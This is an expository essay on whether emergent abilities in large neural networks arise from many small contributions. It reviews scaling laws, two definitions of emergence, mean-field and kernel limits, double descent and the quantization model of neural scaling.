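# Can Emergent Capabilities in Large Neural Networks Be Explained by Many Small Contributions?

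## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Emergent capabilities are abilities that large neural networks have and smaller networks of the same design lack. Most known examples come from language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and include adding three-digit numbers, answering questions in Persian and working through a problem step by step. Engineers choose the network's layout and training procedure but don't program these abilities in, so they test the trained model to find out what it can do.

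One proposed explanation of emergent capabilities is that very many small contributions combine, with no single part of the network responsible, and that with enough contributions the result converges on something general. There are three competing explanations: sudden abilities may be artefacts of how researchers score answers, steady gains that cross a threshold, or signs that a new mechanism has formed inside the network. These explanations are hard to tell apart without fixed terms, because "contribution", "emergent" and "general" each have more than one meaning in the literature.

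### Networks, loss and scale

A neural network consists of simple units, or artificial neurons, each of which does very little. The philosopher Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, gives the usual description: a unit receives numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and sends on a signal that depends on a threshold. For a network with a single layer of n units, the whole computation fits on one line:

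f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂σ(w₂·x + b₂) + … + aₙσ(wₙ·x + bₙ)

Here x is the input, σ is the threshold-like function, and the a, b and w are adjustable numbers called the network's parameters. The output is a sum of n small contributions, which explains much of the claim's appeal.

Large networks stack many such layers. The function σ has to be non-linear, meaning that its output is not just proportional to its input. If it were linear, as Havlík notes, all the layers would merge into one and the network could not solve complicated problems. With a non-linear σ, the effect of an early unit on the answer depends on what the later units do with its signal, so the network as a whole does not compute a single sum, even though each layer adds up its inputs.

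The parameters start as random numbers. Training compares the network's output with the right answer, computes the direction in which a small change to each parameter would reduce the error, makes those changes, and repeats the process many times. The measure of error that training reduces is called the loss. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token. Its loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so the loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 2.30 if it was one tenth. The average loss over a long text measures how badly the model predicts.

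Scale can mean the number of parameters (N), the number of training tokens (D) or the computation spent on training, which is roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 language models and, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), fitted the best-known formula that ties these quantities to loss. Researchers call it the Chinchilla law, after a model from the same work:

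L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by having too little data. Both terms follow power laws, so multiplying the number of parameters or the amount of data by a given factor divides the corresponding term by a constant, whatever the starting scale. Muennighoff and colleagues, in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), fitted the formula to a large collection of web text and got 0.353 for both exponents. With their fitted values, the parameter term adds about 0.35 to the loss of a model with one billion parameters, 0.15 at ten billion and 0.07 at a hundred billion. Each tenfold increase divides the term by 2.25.

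Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the formula's main practical advice, to use about 20 training tokens per parameter for a fixed computing budget, held under three different ways of counting parameters. The exponents were less stable. When they added a constant to every parameter count, or subtracted one, the parameter exponent ranged from 0.20 to 0.48. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula also predicts worse the further one extrapolates beyond the computation used in the fitted runs. Whether the formula should add its parameter and data terms is also open to doubt. Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, found that adding them left an error about three times larger than a form in which the scarcer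 resource, parameters or data, dominates the loss. These findings mean that reproducing one particular exponent is only weak support for a theory of scaling, though they don't cast doubt on the smoothness of the curve. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, also points out that a scaling law may summarise behaviour without giving a complete causal mechanism.

### More text than parameters

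Much of the mathematics that bears on the claim concerns overparameterised networks, which have more adjustable parameters than they need to fit their training data exactly. Belkin (2021), in *Fit without fear*, explains that the extra parameters let the network fit every data point, including noise, and allow a choice among the many settings that do so. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) treats this as the normal situation, with more parameters than data points and infinitely many exact fits. The puzzle is why training finds a fit that also works for new data.

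Comparing the number of parameters with the number of data points is a crude test of whether a model is overparameterised. *Over-parameterization* (2022) objects that anyone can inflate the number of data points by adding redundant ones. It proposes instead that a model is overparameterised if it could still reach a training loss near zero with fewer parameters.

On either test, "overparameterised" describes language models only loosely. Huang and colleagues checked 257 released models against their developers' reports. Among dense models, which use all their parameters on every token, the median model with between one and ten billion parameters had trained on 1,040 tokens per parameter. The median was about 6,800 below one billion parameters and 210 between ten and a hundred billion. Text is repetitive, so a token carries less information than an independent data point, but the loss also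 suggests that the term fits only loosely. The fit by Muennighoff and colleagues gives a minimum loss of about 1.87 on unseen text, and a model that sees most of its training text once or a few times does not memorise all of it. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) traces the faith in scaling to the opposite assumption, that language models are still underparameterised because the data contain more skills than the model has room to keep separate, so the skills interfere with one another. Theorems about networks that can fit everything therefore need a further argument before they apply to a language model.

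### Two meanings of emergence

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) traces the word "emergent" to the writer George Henry Lewes in 1877, and its modern use to the physicist Philip Anderson. In his 1972 essay "More Is Different", Anderson argued that large aggregates of particles show new properties that extrapolating from a few particles does not reveal. In this first sense, emergence is collective behaviour that the parts do not show on their own. Ant colonies and market prices are common examples.

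Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, give a more exact definition. They say a system shows emergence when it has organised itself so that a shorter description can predict its behaviour without the underlying details. For example, engineers can calculate the flow of water from bulk quantities such as pressure without tracking individual molecules. Under this definition emergence can be gradual, as there is "no requirement for discontinuity".

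Researchers disagree about how easily a neural network passes this test. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, holds that every ability of a neural network is emergent, since people design only the network's simple structure and its training procedure. Krakauer and colleagues are stricter. A snowflake gets its order from the interaction of simple, near-identical parts, whereas a language model takes in an enormous amount of ready-made structure from human text, and training adjusts each of its parameters individually. Good performance may therefore reflect only thorough learning, so they want evidence that the network uses a compressed description internally. The stricter reading is more useful here because CSET's doesn't distinguish any ability from the others. It is also demanding, and Berti and colleagues note that most of the 137 abilities on the standard list have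 never been tested this way.

That list belongs to the second sense, which comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* by Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022). They define an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. They add two conditions in the surrounding text. Performance must stay near random guessing up to some critical scale and then rise well above it, and extrapolation from the smaller models must fail to predict the rise. Scale here means training computation or the number of parameters. They leave out the amount of data because many families of models used the same amount for every size. They also warn that the critical scale for an ability is not fixed, since better data can lower it. Without the two added conditions, as CSET remarks, the definition would cover any skill that grows gradually, such as the basketball skills that a professional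 has and a five-year-old lacks. Critics have since replied that many of the jumps in performance come from the scoring rule.

A network can be emergent in Anderson's sense without being emergent in Wei's. *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) describes a memory made of N units that are either on or off, with a connection between every pair. Storing a pattern changes every connection slightly, adding one if the two units agree in that pattern and subtracting one if they differ. When the network starts from a damaged copy of a stored pattern, its units switch on and off until they settle, usually into the complete pattern. This recall is collective, as Anderson's sense requires, because no single unit holds a memory and each connection carries a trace of all of them.

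Yet the way this memory improves with size is predictable. When a network of N units recalls one of n stored patterns, that pattern pushes each unit towards its correct state with an average strength of N/2, while the other patterns add random noise with a typical size of √((n − 1)N/2). With 100 units and 10 patterns, the push is 50 and the noise about 21, so each unit has just under a 1 percent chance of being wrong. With 1,000 units and the same 10 patterns, the push is 500 and the noise about 67, and there are almost no errors. Hopfield's simulations with 30 and 100 units followed this scaling. Recall broke down at about 0.15N patterns, a limit that he expected to hold for all large N. A network of 1,000 units can therefore hold a hundred patterns and one of 30 units only four or five, which satisfies the one-sentence definition of 2022. It fails the condition about prediction, because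 the large network's behaviour can be predicted from measurements on the small one and a line of algebra.

### The claim at its strongest

The strongest form of the claim is that every unit makes a small, unremarkable contribution, that no part of the network holds the ability, and that with enough contributions their accidental features cancel and leave a general solution. On this view, size alone turns a poor imitator into a competent reasoner. Havlík comes close to this view. He suggests that when a network suddenly becomes able to solve some type of mathematical problem, the ability comes from "cooperative contributions from individual neurons" in a system too complex for anyone to predict in practice when the ability will appear.

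The idea and the main complaint against it both predate language models by decades. In *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior; or, The Songs of Eden*, the computer scientist Hillis (1988) considered the hope that a large enough network of artificial neurons would reach a critical mass and begin to think. He called the idea seductive because it implies that people could build intelligence without understanding it. He rejected it as a guide to construction because the concept of emergence alone does not explain how to build such a system or why it would work. In his examples, the rules that govern water molecules produce snowflakes, whirlpools and a sharp boiling point. Calling all three emergent is correct, but it does not explain why the same molecules behave differently in a cloud and in a kettle.

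Hillis also gave an example of an emergent explanation that works. Programmers can simulate a fluid with imaginary particles that all move at one speed along a hexagonal grid and collide like billiard balls. Real molecules don't move this way, but the simulation still produces realistic vortices and turbulence because it preserves a few properties that matter, such as the number of particles and their total energy. The explanation succeeds because it identifies which properties of the parts produce the result and shows that the rest are irrelevant. Physicists who already knew a lot about fluids chose those properties. An equivalent explanation for neural networks would specify the small contributions and the rule by which they combine.

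His own guess was more modest than the critical-mass idea. He thought an emergent network would be a substrate without intelligence of its own, which people would have to fill with human knowledge, somewhat as they teach a child. He estimated that this would take about a billion bits of knowledge, give or take a factor of a hundred. His guess is closer to the view of Krakauer and colleagues, in which the structure comes from the text, than to the hope that a large number of neurons is enough.

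### Four ways for small contributions to combine

"Many small contributions" can describe at least four different processes.

Averaging means that many parts estimate the same thing and their separate errors partly cancel. If a hundred people guess the weight of an ox and err independently, the mean of their guesses is typically off by about a tenth as much as a single guess. Accumulation means that different pieces of knowledge or skill add up, each useful on its own, as when every capital city a pupil learns earns one more mark in a geography quiz. Conjunction means that a task succeeds only if several steps all succeed. A ten-step calculation comes out right 35 percent of the time if each step is 90 percent reliable, and 90 percent of the time if each is 99 percent reliable. Synergy means that parts working together achieve what no average or sum of the separate parts would. For example,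 someone must see both of two tossed coins to know whether they match, because seeing only one gives no clue.

The strongest form of the claim is about averaging, the only case in which contributions "converge" in the ordinary mathematical sense and it hardly matters which ones are missing. But averaging has a weakness as an explanation of competence, because it removes independent errors and keeps shared ones. If a hundred people all mistake the ox for a cow, their guesses will converge closely on the wrong weight. Accumulation also yields steady progress, but each missing piece leaves its own gap. Conjunction fits naturally with the threshold account, since small improvements in every step can take the whole task from usually failing to usually succeeding. Synergy suits the account in which a new mechanism forms, because half of the mechanism may be useless. Havlík's term "cooperative contributions"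 sounds like averaging, but he stresses non-linear interaction, so he means something closer to synergy. Much of the literature blurs averaging and synergy in this way, although evidence for one has little bearing on the other.

### Three questions

The claim runs together three questions that can have different answers.

An explanation of why loss falls smoothly as scale grows has to show how identifiable contributions produce something close to a power law over many orders of magnitude. Averaging and accumulation might each do this.

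Some abilities appear suddenly even though the loss of the same models falls smoothly. Wei and colleagues noted that scoring long answers by exact match can hide gradual improvement, but they doubted that this fully explained the jumps, since they also found them on tasks that only require choosing between options. They suggested that a problem with many sequential steps may need a network whose number of layers is at least proportional to the number of steps, in which case part of the threshold would come from the network rather than the scoring.

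A network could in principle lower its loss by memorising more and more particular cases. But trained networks also succeed on inputs that were absent from their training data, and large language models carry out tasks that nobody specifically trained them for. The question here is why adding parameters, text and computation should favour rules that carry over to new cases, when a larger network also has more room to memorise. Whether this range of skills amounts to general intelligence is a separate dispute.

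## Theory of averaging in very wide networks

Averaging is the most literal reading of the claim, and mathematicians have proved a version of it for networks with a single layer of units. With N now standing for the number of units, the output of such a network is their mean:

f(x) = (1/N) × [a₁σ(w₁·x) + a₂σ(w₂·x) + … + a_Nσ(w_N·x)]

The theorems describe what happens to f as N grows without limit.

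### What the law of large numbers guarantees

Before training, every unit has independent random parameters, so its contribution for a given input x is a random number with some mean and standard deviation s. The network's output is the average of N such contributions. By the law of large numbers, this output converges to a fixed function of x as N grows. By the central limit theorem, the remaining deviation follows a bell curve of width s/√N. If s is 1, a network of 100 units is typically off by 0.1 and one of 10,000 units by 0.01. The mean squared error is s²/N, a rate that experimenters can check on a curve as simple as x².

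Training could break this argument because it makes the units depend on one another. Each step changes a unit's parameters in proportion to the network's current error, which depends on all the other units. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos (2018), in *Mean Field Analysis of Neural Networks*, proved that the convergence still holds. The other units affect a given unit only through the network's output, and in a very wide network each unit has little influence on that output. All the units are then updated using the same, nearly predictable error, and the units in any small group behave as if they were independent. The trained network converges to one deterministic model even though its starting parameters and the order of its training examples are random. The proof requires the number of training steps to grow in proportion to N.

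As a check, Sirignano and Spiliopoulos trained networks of 1,000 to 250,000 units on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. The distribution of trained parameters was nearly identical across networks with 10,000 or more units. In a second paper with the same main title, they proved the matching central limit theorem, which shows that fluctuations around the limit are bell-shaped and of order 1/√N for a network of N units.

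Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden (2018), in *Trainability and Accuracy of Neural Networks*, derived the same rates less rigorously and confirmed them on a function from the physics of magnets with up to 25 input dimensions. They also found that, under certain conditions, the fluctuations shrink to order 1/N if training goes on long enough. This is better than averaging independent guesses can do, because training adjusts the units together to reduce their remaining combined error.

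Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, studied a problem that fits the claim well, because many small, lopsided contributions combine into a general rule. The inputs are points in 40 dimensions, half from a wide cloud and half from a narrow cloud with the same centre, and the network has to sort them by cloud. Only a point's distance from the centre matters. No single unit can measure this distance, because each one responds only to how far the point lies along one direction. But when the units point in all directions, their directional biases cancel and their average depends only on distance. In a simulation with 800 units, the trained weights closely followed the equation the paper derives for an infinitely wide network.

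The theorem does not guarantee that the rule is good. Mei and colleagues explain that training moves each unit's parameters continuously and cannot move units freely from one region to another, so even an infinitely wide network may get stuck. In one of their examples, their equation predicts that training will fail, and adding units makes the network converge more reliably on the wrong function. They also proved that with some noise added to the training steps and a penalty on large parameters, training generally comes close to the best solution in a number of steps that does not depend on N.

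A network with N units can achieve an error within about 1/N of the lowest error possible with infinitely many units. Once N is much larger than the number of parameters in each unit, adding more units barely changes the network's performance.

### Two limits and what the units learn

Dividing by N is a choice, and a different divisor leads to a different limit. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, in effect divide by √N. Training can then change the output by 1 by changing each unit's contribution by only 1/√N, if all the changes are in the same direction. With 10,000 units, changes of 0.01 add up to 100, and dividing by √10,000 gives 1. If the divisor is N, the same change in the output requires each unit's contribution to change by about 1. A very wide network can therefore learn with almost no change in its units when the divisor is √N, but not when it is N.

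Jacot and colleagues proved that, in their limit, a single function of two inputs governs how the network learns. They named it the neural tangent kernel:

K(x, x′) = sum over all parameters θ of (∂f(x)/∂θ) × (∂f(x′)/∂θ)

Each term multiplies the effect of one parameter on the output for x by its effect on the output for x′. A large total means that training on x′ changes the output for x. In a narrow network, the kernel is random and changes during training. As the layers widen, it converges to a fixed function and stays constant throughout training. Jacot and colleagues remark that the change in each unit shrinks towards zero, while the collective change remains significant.

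This kernel limit is the purest mathematical form of the claim, because the network learns while no part of it changes noticeably. Learning in this limit is also predictable. For squared error, the network's mistakes split into fixed components, and each shrinks exponentially at its own constant rate.

In the kernel limit, however, the network can only recombine the random features it started with. Dividing by N instead gives the mean-field limit, in which the units do change. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on both limits and concludes that the kernel limit omits feature learning, the process by which a network's internal signals adapt to the data. Theories based on the kernel limit therefore tend to overestimate how much data a real network needs. The kernel limit may still describe some training in practice,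 since there is evidence that fine-tuning, the further training of a finished language model on a narrower task, stays close to it.

Simon and colleagues illustrate the difference with a network of 200 units trained to imitate a network of three. When they multiplied the large network's output by 30, its loss fell while its weights barely moved, as in the kernel limit. When they multiplied the output by 0.1, the weights grew and clustered around the three directions that the small network used. Averaging still takes place within each cluster, whose units are near copies of one another, so losing one unit hardly matters. But each cluster computes a different part of the function, and losing a whole cluster would remove that part. Networks that learn features therefore fit the claim only in part, because identifiable groups of units are responsible for the result, even though no single unit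 is.

### Why extra parameters need not do harm

According to classical statistics, a model with too few parameters cannot capture the pattern in its data and one with too many memorises noise, so error on new data should follow a U-shaped curve as parameters are added. In many modern networks, the error instead falls, rises to a peak where the model has just enough parameters to fit the training data exactly, and then falls again. Researchers call this double descent. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) lists double descent and scaling laws among the observations that it would be worth seeking a theory for.

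At the peak there is essentially one exact fit, and noise in the data distorts it. Beyond the peak there are many exact fits, and training determines which one the network learns. *Deep learning* (2021) describes this as a bias toward some solutions over others that fit equally well. Classical theory gives no reason to expect the bias to be strong enough when the data are noisy, but in practice it often is.

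Averaging accounts for much of the second descent. *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning* (2019) reports that in networks of fixed depth with P parameters, random differences between trained networks shrink in proportion to P^(−1/4). The extra error they cause on new data shrinks roughly as P^(−1/2), and measurements on MNIST agreed. The P^(−1/4) rate matches the 1/√N rule because the number of parameters in a deep network grows as the square of its width. If size helps only by cancelling random differences, averaging the outputs of several smaller networks should help as much. It nearly does, provided each network is somewhat larger than the minimum size needed to fit its training data.

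In a rough comparison, loss in language models falls more slowly than it would if extra parameters only averaged away randomness. Averaging gives a rate of P^(−1/2), at which ten times as many parameters divide the extra error by 3.2. The fit by Muennighoff and colleagues to language models gave a factor of 2.25, and every exponent Schaeffer and colleagues obtained under altered parameter counts was below one half.

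Averaging also does not explain why the limit itself should perform well on new data. One answer comes from ridge regression, a method that fits a weighted sum of features to data while penalising large weights. Neuroscience News' *Why Massive AI Models Actually Generalize Better* describes work by the physicists Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, who show that the random fluctuations of a finite sample act like an additional penalty. When they adjust the size of the penalty to account for these fluctuations, the noisy problem behaves like a simple one.

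A small calculation shows how this limits the harm from noise when a model has more parameters than examples. Suppose there are 100 examples, 10 strong features with variance 100 and 1,000 weak features with variance 1, and no explicit penalty. The effective penalty κ is the value at which v/(v + κ), summed over the variances v of all the features, equals the number of examples, so here κ is 10. On average the fit keeps 100/110, or 91 percent, of the true weight on each strong feature and 1/11, or 9 percent, on each weak one. It spreads the noise over the 1,000 weak features in small contributions that largely cancel on a new input. The model reproduces every noisy example exactly, yet the noise adds only about a fifth of its own variance to the error on new data. This works only when the useful information is in the strong features, because the shrinkage discards most of what is in the weak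 ones.

In *The Universality Lens*, Feder, Urbanke and Fogel (2025) use the theory of universal prediction to give a different answer. Their learner averages the predictions of all the models in a huge class, giving more weight to those that have predicted well so far. Its regret is the extra loss it suffers compared with a predictor that knew the true process from the start. This regret depends on the share of the class that lies close to the true process, however many models the class contains. If one model in a million is nearly right, the total regret is about ln(1,000,000) = 13.8 units of loss, or 0.014 per example over a thousand examples. A rule that many parameter settings can express takes up a larger share of the class, so the learner finds it sooner.

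This theory comes closer than the other accounts to explaining why a large model should learn a general solution. But it averages over many whole models, whereas ordinary training produces only one. Its result applies to a trained network only if training tends to find the kinds of solution that occupy the most parameter space.

### Overwired organisms

*Generalization as the great leap in evolvability* (Frank, 2026) argues that surplus parameters help living things, as they help other systems that learn. Frank treats natural selection as a learning algorithm whose parameters are the connections in a gene-regulatory network, with past environments as the training data and new environments as the test. From double descent he infers that networks with many surplus connections should arrive at broad solutions, such as recognising snakes in general, while sparser ones memorise specifics, such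 as the outline of a rattlesnake. He predicts that yeast should generalise more than bacteria, multicellular organisms more than single cells, and old regulatory circuits more than recent ones.

Part of his reasoning is that in a network with barely enough connections, errors build up along the few directions that past environments seldom tested, so a new environment in one of those directions exposes them all at once. With many more connections, he argues, the error spreads over many small mismatches, and a new environment exposes only a few of them.

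The article extends the theory to biology but presents no new data, so it adds no evidence for the theory. Because double descent has a peak, extra wiring helps only once a network can fit its whole history, and before that it may do harm. Frank expects the peak to have its full effect in evolution, since selection penalises complexity only weakly, but he does not estimate which side of it bacteria or yeast are on. Comparing the two would not settle whether extra wiring helps, because they differ in much besides the number of regulatory connections. He also cites work in which simulated circuits generalised after evolving in varying environments, which suggests that varied experience might produce the effect without surplus wiring. A convincing test would vary the number of connections while holding the history of environments fixed.

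### A limit as a definition of emergence

Shu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models*, go further than the width theorems and define emergence as convergence. They write performance as a function E(N, P, K), where N is now the amount of training data, P the number of parameters and K the number of training steps. E depends on how far the model's loss on new data exceeds the lowest possible loss. They say that a model displays emergent intelligence if E approaches a limit as N, P and K all go to infinity, and they define that intelligence as the limit's value. A scaling law is the rate at which E approaches this limit.

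Most of the paper concerns the conditions under which such a limit exists. Shu and colleagues keep the width of the network fixed and let its depth grow, so the model is an endless chain of blocks T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, each acting on the output of the one before. Given some regularity assumptions, they prove that the chain converges exactly when two conditions hold. First, from some layer onwards every block must satisfy Lip(T) ≤ 1. Lip(T) is the long-run stretching factor of a block:

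Lip(T) = limit of L(Tⁿ)^(1/n) as n grows

L(Tⁿ) is the largest factor by which n applications of the block can stretch the distance between two inputs. The other condition is that the blocks approach a common block T quickly enough that the sum of their differences from T is finite.

The first condition of Shu and colleagues places emergence at Lip(T) = 1, where the signal neither explodes nor dies out and different inputs can lead to different outputs. If each of a hundred layers stretches distances by a factor of 1.1, a tiny difference between inputs grows almost 14,000-fold and the output becomes unstable. With a factor of 0.9, the difference shrinks to less than a thirty-thousandth of its original size, and as more layers are added, all inputs approach the same output.

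Shu and colleagues' chain converges because its later layers change the signal less and less. This differs from averaging, where the mean of many units converges because their errors cancel. Layers could in principle also cancel one another's errors, but the theorem does not depend on this.

Their experiments mainly bear on stability. They trained two models with a billion parameters each on 20 billion tokens. One rescaled the signal after each block, as in OpenAI's early language model GPT-1, and the other rescaled it before each block, as in GPT-1's successor, GPT-2. The theory gives an infinite Lip number for the GPT-1 design and, under an extra assumption about the blocks, at most 1 for the GPT-2 design. The GPT-2 design averaged 47.6 percent over 13 tests and the GPT-1 design 34.9 percent. In further runs with 6 to 96 layers, the loss of the GPT-1 design fell at first and then jumped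 to a high plateau, a problem that worsened with depth. These results support the Lip number as a warning sign of failed training, but they are little evidence about emergence, because a network whose training has collapsed would score badly under any theory of it.

They also took signals from inside five released language models and fed them separately into each layer. Signals from deep in a model passed almost unchanged through most later layers, but not through the last few. The second condition predicts this, but so does the ordinary design of these models, in which each layer adds its result to its input.

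The resulting scaling law bounds the remaining error by a sum of three terms, proportional to N^(−1/2), P^(−1/2) and β^K, with β below 1. Error should therefore fall at least as fast as the inverse square root of data and parameters. The exponents measured in language models are smaller, so at least one assumption does not hold for those models. One likely candidate is the assumption that the loss is convex, with a single valley. Mei and colleagues point out that this is untrue of neural networks in general.

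Identifying emergence with the limit is harder to defend. A model family that guesses at random at every size has a limit, the chance score, so it would count as emergent. So would a family that improves by ever smaller steps, even if its scores never surprised anyone. The limit also doesn't determine the score at any particular size. Changing a family's scores at every size up to a trillion parameters would leave the limit the same, although every jump that researchers have reported lies in that range. Finally, the criterion applies to a whole family at once, so it can't distinguish a small model from a large one of the same design, whereas Wei and colleagues defined emergence as a difference between the two.

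Shu and colleagues allow for sudden improvement but attribute it to the scoring function, which may be discrete or discontinuous. This amounts to the metric-artefact explanation, which does not depend on the limit. Their theory is better read as an account of when it is safe to keep adding layers.

### From weak evidence to new abilities

Averaging can turn weak ability into strong ability. Suppose many voters each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 51 percent of the time, with independent errors. A majority of 100 voters is right about 58 percent of the time, a majority of 1,000 about 74 percent and a majority of 10,000 about 98 percent. The large group's ability is not emergent in Wei's sense, because its accuracy follows from the 51 percent and the number of voters, though someone who tested only small groups might mistake it for something new.

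Averaging also depends on each voter's 1 percent edge over chance. If each is right exactly half the time, a million voters do no better than one. The units in the two-cloud problem had such an edge because a point far from the centre tends to lie far out along any given direction, so each unit carried a little evidence about distance. To tell whether two coins match, a network needs units that combine both coins, because averaging units that each receive only one is useless. Random starting weights supply plenty of suitable units when there are only two inputs, but when the two relevant inputs are hidden among thousands, training has to build them, which is called feature learning. Simon and colleagues cite proofs that networks which learn features need less data than kernel methods on problems of this type, where the answer depends on a few directions in a large space.

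Many theorists nonetheless believe that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to an infinite one, much as a weather model on a grid approximates a continuous atmosphere. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis. If it is right, the abilities of a large model belong to the infinite network, and small models lack them because they approximate it too crudely. The hypothesis is not yet precise or proved. It would be wrong if being finite gave networks a general advantage that nothing else could provide.

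Even if the hypothesis is true, averaging would be only part of the explanation. Simon and colleagues note that a network with unlimited parameters and a fixed set of data can fit those data perfectly, so this limit does not reproduce the scaling curves of real models. A theory of those curves probably has to let data and parameters grow together. More data can then change the function the network converges to, because the network can learn rare facts and skills that hardly appeared in a smaller collection of text. This improvement comes from accumulation and could not have been produced by averaging over the smaller collection.

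## Theory of how many sudden steps add up to a smooth curve

In theories of accumulation, a larger network does better because it has learned more separate pieces of knowledge, not because it estimates one thing with less noise. In these theories, a network either has a piece or lacks it, so it gains each one in a sudden step. If there are very many pieces and most of them matter only rarely, these steps can add up to a smooth power law.

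### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, worked out the best-known theory of this type. They call the pieces quanta, after Max Planck's assumption in 1900 that energy comes in discrete chunks. A quantum is an indivisible module that retrieves a fact, carries out an algorithm or supplies some other basic skill. The theory rests on three hypotheses:

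1. Many prediction problems break down into a list of quanta. A network has either learned a given quantum or not, and its performance depends only on which ones it has.
2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first. Scaling up takes the network further down the same list.
3. The frequencies with which predictions use the quanta follow a power law, so a few quanta matter constantly and a great many matter rarely.

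The power law for loss follows in a few lines. Let the k-th quantum matter for a share p_k of all predictions:

p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1)

Here α is a positive number that sets how quickly the frequencies fall off, and ζ(α+1) is the sum of k^(−(α+1)) over all k, which makes the shares add up to 1. Assume that each prediction depends on one quantum, and that its loss is b if the network lacks that quantum and a smaller value a if the network has it. A network with the first n quanta then has an average loss of a, plus (b − a) times the combined share of the quanta it lacks. The sum of k^(−(α+1)) over every k above n is close to n^(−α)/α, so

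L(n) − a ≈ (b − a) / (α ζ(α+1)) × n^(−α)

The left-hand side is the reducible loss, which is therefore proportional to n^(−α).

If α = 0.4, the missing quanta affect about 13 percent of predictions when the network has learned the first 100 quanta, 5 percent when it has learned 1,000 and 2 percent when it has learned 10,000. Each tenfold increase in quanta leaves 10^(−0.4), or about 40 percent, of the reducible loss. The individual steps are too small to see because learning the n-th quantum removes only about α/n of the reducible loss, which is 0.4 percent at the hundredth quantum and 0.004 percent at the ten-thousandth.

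To connect quanta with scale, Michaud and colleagues assume that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters. The number of quanta a network can hold is then proportional to its number of parameters N, and the reducible loss falls as N^(−α). For data, they assume that learning a quantum requires a certain number of training examples that use it. The loss then falls more slowly with the number of examples D, as D^(−α/(α+1)). It falls with the same exponent in the number of training steps if the time needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency. With α = 0.4, ten times as much data leaves 52 percent of the reducible loss, compared with 40 percent for ten times as many parameters.

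The same formulas predict when a particular ability should appear. If one skill is a tenth as common in the text as another, a network needs ten times as much data to learn it, but only about five times as many parameters. Michaud and colleagues suggest that forecasters could use such estimates. The scores of smaller models would not be enough for a forecast, because the score on a task that needs one quantum stays flat until the network learns that quantum. An ability can therefore be emergent in the sense of Wei and colleagues while the total loss remains predictable.

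### How well the theory fits language models

In the theory, the parameter exponent determines the data exponent. If the parameter exponent is 0.353, the data exponent should be 0.26, but Muennighoff and colleagues got 0.353 for both. The mismatch is not decisive, because the parameter exponent changes a lot depending on how researchers count parameters.

The theory is more successful in predicting that the scarcer resource should dominate the loss, as Huang and colleagues found, because parameters and data each limit the number of quanta and only the tighter limit counts. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) replaces this hard limit with a smooth formula, in which the reciprocal of the number of quanta learned is the sum of the reciprocals of the two limits. If parameters and data would each allow a million quanta, the network learns half a million; if data would instead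 allow a hundred million, it learns about 990,000. The paper presents the formula as a convenient interpolation that the theory motivates but does not require. Michaud and colleagues also concede that the two limits are not really independent, since larger networks learn more from the same data.

To test the third hypothesis, Michaud and colleagues searched for quanta in a language model with 19 million parameters, not counting those that encode the vocabulary. They took 10,000 tokens that the model predicted correctly and confidently, and computed how training on each token would change the parameters. They then grouped tokens whose changes pointed in similar directions, assuming that the model uses the same module to predict them. Many of the groups made sense, such as one of tokens that continued a sequence of numbers.

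The loss exponent of this family of models, 0.083, implies that group size should fall with rank as k^(−1.08). The measured exponent was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This agrees with the theory, but the test is weak because the range also includes the value that would match an exponent of 0.353. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) adds that groups found in this way often do not correspond to skills that people can interpret.

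The theory can be useful even without exact exponents. One network design may be able to perform some artificial tasks that another cannot perform at all, yet its advantage on ordinary text is a smooth improvement in loss. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses the theory to explain this. If text contains a great many small tasks, being able to perform some that the other design cannot would improve the total loss gradually.

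### Monogenic and polygenic predictions

The derivation assumed that each prediction depends on a single quantum. Michaud and colleagues call such predictions monogenic, by analogy with cystic fibrosis, which depends on one gene. A polygenic prediction benefits from several quanta, much as height depends on many genes. Loss on a monogenic prediction should drop at one scale, while loss on a polygenic prediction should fall a little each time the network gains a relevant quantum. A whole task would therefore improve steadily if its quanta are far apart on the list, and suddenly if they are close together.

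In the Pythia family of language models, loss on most tokens improves at several model sizes, so under the theory most tokens would have to be polygenic. This is a problem for the theory because a token's loss would also improve gradually if there were no discrete steps. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a smooth process may be the simpler explanation, and say that their riskiest assumption is probably that everything the model learns is discrete. Sharp drops in loss aren't conclusive evidence either, because they may be accidents of a single training run. Ruling this out would take several runs with different seeds at each model size.

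Michaud and colleagues also treat the quanta as independent, though they suspect that some depend on others. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. If a skill has prerequisites, its frequency alone does not determine when a network learns it, so a forecast based on frequency may be too early.

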